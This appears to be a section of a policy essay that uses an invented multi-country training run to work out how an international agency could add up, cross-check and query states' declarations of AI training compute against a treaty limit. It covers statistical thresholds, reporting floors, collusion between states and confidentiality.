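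### What current proposals leave open

No major proposal from 2025 or 2026 seems to set out a procedure for this. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals covers technical measures, including reports on compute use. It leaves to later research what should trigger a response to a violation and how signatories would settle disputes.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further, requiring an advance report for larger runs that includes the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. This duty covers runs by any entity within the state's jurisdiction. If a developer in one country trains in three others, each of the four governments could read the duty as covering the whole run or only the part on its own soil. The draft's articles on training and on chips don't specify which reading is right or how to add the parts. They also require written approval from American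 and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility", which seems to assume that each run uses only one facility.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the closest existing procedure, which was designed for American export controls. Each cloud company would use the hardware formula to calculate the FLOP it had supplied to each customer, check the result against the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year. Because a customer could split its work among several companies, the companies would also share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same problem for customers who split their work among jurisdictions.

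This procedure adds up reports from companies that answer to a single American regulator, which as of July 2026 had no direct rules on cloud access. An international agency would be adding up reports from governments and could not simply demand their records. The procedure below is therefore an illustration with invented numbers. It borrows the use of customer totals from Avellar and Grunewald and most of the rest from arms control.

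### The run and its rules

A developer trains one model from 1 November to 29 January in data centres in states A, B and C. The developer's home state is a fourth country. The agreement limits a training run to 10 units of 10^24 FLOP each, or 10^25 FLOP in total, which is the same limit as in one of the eight proposals. About 2,600 H100s could reach it in 90 days at half their peak 16-bit speed. A higher limit would not change the reasoning.

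Before the training run starts, the home state obtains a random number from the agency to identify the run. The developer gives this identifier to every data-centre operator, and the operators attach it to each job. A customer number would not be enough, because one customer may train several models. The identifier also has to stay with the model during any later training. Otherwise the developer could stop at 9 units, save the model and continue under a new number. The draft treaty instead addresses this problem with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

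All four states use the same counting rule. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls for clear standards on how developers measure and report training compute, and an agreement between governments would need them even more. The draft treaty's rule is a reasonable start. States count the operations in the developer's number format or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by changing formats.

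The rule must also cover work that supports the training without being part of it. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* identifies three sources of compute: training the student, training the teacher and producing the teacher's outputs. Most policies count only the first. Under those policies, if the teacher ran in state C and the student trained in A and B, C could honestly declare nothing. In this example, states count the compute used to train the student and to produce the teacher's outputs for it, and they record the teacher's own training under the teacher's identifier. Other choices would be defensible if all four states made the same one.

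Finally, each state declares its part of the run from beginning to end, even if the run crosses a calendar year.

Each figure has a standard error of 10%, which is somewhat optimistic for an outside estimate. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes a small experiment on two V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A monitor that could not see the code estimated the FLOP of simulated training jobs, with a median error of 10.4% on jobs it had not used for calibration. If the errors were roughly normal, the standard error would be about 15%. A developer with good logs should be more accurate.

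### Adding the hosts' figures

The host states declare 4.2, 3.1 and 2.0 units, a total of 9.3. Their standard errors are 0.42, 0.31 and 0.20. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is

√(0.42² + 0.31² + 0.20²) = 0.56

Two standard errors above 9.3 is 10.4, so the true total could plausibly exceed the limit even if nobody has left anything out.

The errors may not be independent. All three hosts might have taken the same utilisation figure from the developer, or calibrated their meters on the same reference jobs. In the extreme case one mistake affects every figure equally, and the standard errors simply add:

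0.42 + 0.31 + 0.20 = 0.93

Two standard errors above the total is then 11.2. The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, but the agency cannot tell where from the three numbers alone, so each host has to explain how it arrived at its figure.

A cautious agreement might require the total plus two standard errors to stay below the limit. With the work divided in these proportions, the largest run a developer could safely declare would be 8.9 units if the errors were independent and 8.3 if they were fully shared. The developer would lose up to a sixth of its allowance to poor measurement, which would at least give it a reason to measure well.

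### Comparing the paired declarations

The home state has asked its developer how much training took place in each country, and declares 4.3, 3.2 and 3.0 units. The agency tests each gap against its standard error, as nuclear operators do with shipper-receiver differences:

| Host | Host's figure | Home state's figure | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
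| A | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Total | 9.3 | 10.5 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.4 |

Only C's gap stands out. A discrepancy threshold of two standard errors would lead to a query, while a threshold of three would not.

The bottom row shows why the home state should break its figure down by host. If it had declared only the total of 10.5, the agency would have seen a gap of 1.4 standard errors, too small to cross either threshold. The noise in the large, accurate declarations from A and B would have hidden the omission in C.

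The agency also shouldn't average 9.3 and 10.5, which would give 9.9, just inside the limit. Averaging makes sense when two people have measured the same thing with random error, but if C has left something out, the average still leaves out half of it.

### A query that produces a number

The agency sends C a query under the run's identifier, without naming the developer or the model. C has ten days to reply, as it would under the clarification procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must choose a cause from a list, as on the OPCW's form, but here every cause has to lead to a figure that the agency can add:

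| Cause the host selects | What it must supply | What the agency adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | Dated job records for the missing days | The host's figure plus the missing amount |
| Wrong counting rule | The calculation under the agreed rule | The recalculated figure |
| Work belonged to another run | The other run's identifier | The amount, moved to the correct run |
| Wrong utilisation | A timed re-run of part of the work | A figure based on the measured utilisation |
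| Not identified | Its original records | The higher figure, until inspectors settle the matter |

The last row differs most from chemical practice, where both figures stay on file if the cause of a mismatch is "not identified". Counting the higher figure gives whichever state benefits from the lower one a reason to keep looking for the cause.

The query should also require the operator to stop deleting records. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep confidential data for only a short time, perhaps days, to protect it, especially when nothing looks wrong. With a ten-day deadline, the evidence could then disappear before the reply was due. Even an immediate query may come too late for work done in November, so the operator should keep at least its job records until the agency has closed the run.

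C quickly finds that its national system stopped counting on 31 December, as for an annual chemical declaration, and so left out 29 days of work in January. That work adds 0.9 units, so C corrects its figure from 2.0 to 2.9. The remaining gap of 0.1 is well within the expected error.

The agency should still inspect some of the January records, because the correction moves the total across the limit. The host's explanation is probably true, but a host that had deliberately hidden 0.9 units could give the same answer once it learned that the home state had reported them. At Thorp, staff accepted a comfortable explanation of a large difference, and the plant kept running.

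### What a total of 10.2 means

The corrected total is

4.2 + 3.1 + 2.9 = 10.2

If the errors are independent, the estimated total has a standard error of 0.60, so it is over the limit of 10 by only a third of a standard error. With no other evidence, the agency could estimate about a 63% chance that the true total exceeds the limit. If the home state's figures are independent, averaging the two sides' figures is now reasonable because both describe the same work. The average is 10.35 with a standard error of 0.43, which raises the chance to about 79%. That is still weak evidence for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

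More measurement would not easily settle the question. For an excess of 0.2 to equal two standard errors, the standard error of the total would have to be 0.1, or about 1% of the total. Even with independent errors, each host's figure would have to be accurate to about 1.7%. State A's figure contributes about half of the variance, so inspectors should begin there, even though A's two reports agree. But reducing A's error from 10% to 2% would lower the standard error of the total only from 0.60 to 0.43.

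The agreement therefore has to say in advance whether uncertainty in the total counts for or against developers. If the agency may find a breach only when the total is at least two standard errors above the limit of 10 units, developers can declare up to about 11.3 units without consequence if the errors are independent, or 12.5 if they are shared. Requiring totals to stay two standard errors below the limit would instead punish honest developers for imprecise instruments.

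A better rule would be to accept the states' corrected declarations, which put the run over the limit. The developer knew that its estimate was uncertain and could have planned a smaller run. But the penalty should reflect how small and doubtful the excess is. Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcers could respond to ambiguous evidence with a partial penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones. Here the agency might deduct 0.2 units from the developer's next run, which would remove most of the benefit of going slightly over the limit without treating a bookkeeping error as an attempt to deceive.

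The penalty would do nothing about the model, which already exists. If the limit is meant to keep dangerous models from being built, the agency needs warning before the run ends. Monthly running totals would have shown the trend by early January. Baker and colleagues observe that states can usually make verification faster by checking more often, though costs rise roughly in proportion. For a 90-day run, filing three reports instead of one seems like little extra work.

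### Which gaps deserve a query

The standard-error test caught the problem in this example, but partly by luck. Suppose the missing unit had been in A instead of C, so that A declared 4.2 and the home state 5.2. Because larger figures have larger errors, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors. The agency would not query it, although the total would be just as wrong. A threshold in standard errors allows the largest gaps for the largest hosts, where an omission can do the most harm.

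The result also depends on the assumed error. With a standard error of 15%, closer to what *FLOP Around and Find Out* implies, C's gap falls to 1.8 standard errors, so the two-error test does not flag it either. A threshold based on the European Commission's 30% margin would also miss it, because a true figure of 2.5 would be within that margin of both reports.

A fixed threshold applies equally to all hosts but produces many needless queries. If the agency asked about every gap above 0.5 units, it would catch the missing unit in either state. It would also query at least one host in 59% of honestly declared runs with true parts of 4.2, 3.1 and 2.0.

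What the agency most needs to know is whether a gap could carry the total past the limit. It can find out by taking the higher of the two figures for each part:

4.3 + 3.2 + 3.0 = 10.5

Because the result is more than 10, the agency asks about the gaps, starting with the largest, until those that remain are too small to put the run over the limit. The hosts' total of 9.3 leaves 0.7 units of room, and the gaps for A and B add up to 0.2, so the agency has to ask only about C. If the result were 10 or less, no choice between the declared figures could put the run over the limit, and resolving the gaps would not be urgent.

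| Trigger for a query | Missing unit in C | Same gap in A | Honest runs of 9.3 units with at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap above 0.5 units | Query | Query | 59% |
| Gap above two standard errors | Query | No query | 13% |
| Gap above three standard errors | No query | No query | 0.8% |
| Higher figures exceed the limit | Query | Query | 35% |

The last column assumes independent errors of 10%. The limit-based trigger performs poorly in that column because a run of 9.3 units is close to the limit of 10. For honest runs of 8.5 units, divided in the same proportions, its false-alarm rate drops to about 1%, while the fixed threshold would still raise an alarm in more than half of them. The limit-based trigger also catches small gaps that add up. If ten hosts each declared 0.1 units less than the home state, no single gap would look suspicious, but together they would total 1 unit,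 more than the 0.7 units left below the limit.

The agency should not ignore large gaps in small runs altogether. If C declares 0.5 units and the home state declares 1.5, the total may be far below the limit, but one of the two states has a serious reporting problem that could matter in the next run. The agency could use the two-error test for ordinary correspondence, with a generous deadline, and reserve the ten-day query for gaps that could decide whether a run is legal.

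An inspection should follow automatically if the host misses the deadline, if it answers "not identified" while the higher figures exceed the limit, or if a correction takes the total over the limit. Baker and colleagues point out that the burden of such a focused investigation also gives the inspected party a reason to report carefully. They note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful for the simple requests for clarification that come before an inspection.

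### How low the reporting floor must be

So far every host has declared something. If the agreement has a reporting floor, the most that can go undeclared is

undeclared compute = reporting floor × number of hosts below it

With a floor of 0.1 units, seven more hosts just below it could use up the 0.7 units of room in the example without breaking a reporting rule.

A floor for each data centre would be even more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that uses 100,000 H100s in 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. At half their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would perform 10 units in about 2.3 days, and each site would contribute only 0.5. A floor slightly above 0.5 units per site would leave all of a run at the limit uncounted. Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford such a split, even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

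To keep the undeclared amount below 5% of the limit across 20 sites, the floor could be no higher than 0.025 units, or 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A site with 5,000 H100s would pass that in under three hours, so its operator would have to report nearly every substantial job.

The run identifier could allow the floor to apply once, to the whole run. Every host would report any work with an identifier, however small, but would not have to report jobs that weren't part of a large run. The floor would no longer grow with the number of hosts, though the agency would still depend on developers to request identifiers for their large runs.

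### Two reports from one developer

The most serious weakness of paired declarations is that both figures may come from the developer's own log. If they do, a match is almost no evidence that either figure is correct, and a mismatch is more alarming than one between two separate measurements. Suppose the errors in C's 2.0 and the home state's 3.0 have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the gap then falls from 0.36 to 0.18, so the same gap is now 5.4 standard errors.

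The best reply is to make the two states use different methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, discusses verifying declared compute by checking whether hardware-based and parameter-based estimates agree. The host could work from the chip-hours that the cloud company billed, and the home state from the model's parameters and the number of tokens processed at each site. The study adds that cloud companies can potentially verify how much compute a customer used without seeing proprietary information. To hide a quarter of the work, the developer would have to falsify its token counts and also either get the cloud company to bill for fewer chip-hours or pass off the extra hours as something else.

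This reply is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, because there is no bill. The agency then needs its own measurement, which a determined operator can also distort. *FLOP Around and Find Out* tested a monitor against jobs designed to deceive it. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the monitor underestimated the work by 41%. A 41% underestimate would turn a true 7.1 units in state A into an estimate of 4.2. So the agency should record where each figure came from, and should not count two figures from the same source as two pieces of evidence.

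### States that omit the same part

If C and the home state both leave out C's part, the agency receives 7.3 units from the hosts and 7.5 from the home state. The declarations match, and the total is well below the limit. Changing the discrepancy threshold would not reveal the omission.

The home state has a motive to say nothing about C. In the example, it volunteered a total of 10.5, which put its own developer over the limit. A government that wanted the developer to succeed might prefer to leave C out, particularly if C's government profited from the data centre.

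More witnesses would make collusion harder. Data centres that train one model together have to exchange results, so A's and B's operators should know that they are sending data elsewhere. The agreement could require every host to list the other sites it exchanged data with during the run. C's part would then appear in up to four reports instead of two, although a developer could try to disguise it by relaying the traffic through another country. The chip register is a further check, because C would still have to account for its chips.

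Employees are another source. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and whistleblowers could come from suppliers and construction firms as well as the developer. They concede that a state might divide up the work so well, or command so much loyalty, that nobody who understood the violation would report it. These measures increase the number of people and governments that must cooperate in an omission, but they can't rule one out.

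### Hosts and developers outside the agreement

Suppose instead that C never joined the agreement and has no duty to declare anything to the agency. The home state can still declare 3.0 units for C, since it has authority over the developer. The agency would add that figure to the declarations from A and B and get 10.3, but it would have no second report for nearly a third of the total. If the home state didn't declare the units for C either, the agency's total would be only 7.3.

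The simplest remedy is for members to forbid their developers from training large models in non-member states. Members still couldn't verify how much compute was used there, but any such training would be a violation, which a single invoice or witness could prove. The draft treaty would go much further and deny non-members access to significant numbers of AI chips. That would solve the problem if it worked, but it requires a coalition strong enough to control the supply, and non-members would keep the chips they already own.

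In the reverse case, a developer from a non-member state could rent capacity in A, B and C. All three hosts would report, but no home state would check their figures or break down the total. Members could refuse to rent large amounts of compute to such a developer unless it gave the agency the missing declaration itself. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only one of the eight proposals restricts non-members' access to cloud computing.

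### Keeping the size of a run secret

A developer may not want competitors to know how much compute went into its latest model, and a government may regard the figure as a national secret. The procedure doesn't require anyone to publish the figure, and only the agency has to combine the reports. Each host knows only its own part and can't learn anything about the model from the random identifier. The home state knows the total, but it would need that to enforce the limit anyway.

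States that don't trust the agency's staff could give the work to a computer that they have all inspected. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests could reveal only whether a party had complied, and that verifiers could ask for more detail if a result was unclear. For most runs, a result of "below the limit" would be enough.

A yes or no is least useful in a case like this one, because "above the limit" would cover both a total of 10.2 and one of 14, which call for very different responses. The computer would need at least one more possible answer, "too close to tell", which would allow the agency's inspectors to see the figures for the parts in doubt. In the example, they would see C's two figures first, and A's only if they had to reduce the uncertainty further.

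The limit-based trigger also leaks some information. If C receives a ten-day query only when a gap could put a run over the limit, C can infer from the query that the run is close to 10 units. C knows that its own part is between 2 and 3, so it can work out that the other hosts performed about 7. The agency could make this inference less reliable by sending the same urgent query about randomly selected smaller runs, though this would create some unnecessary work for honest hosts.
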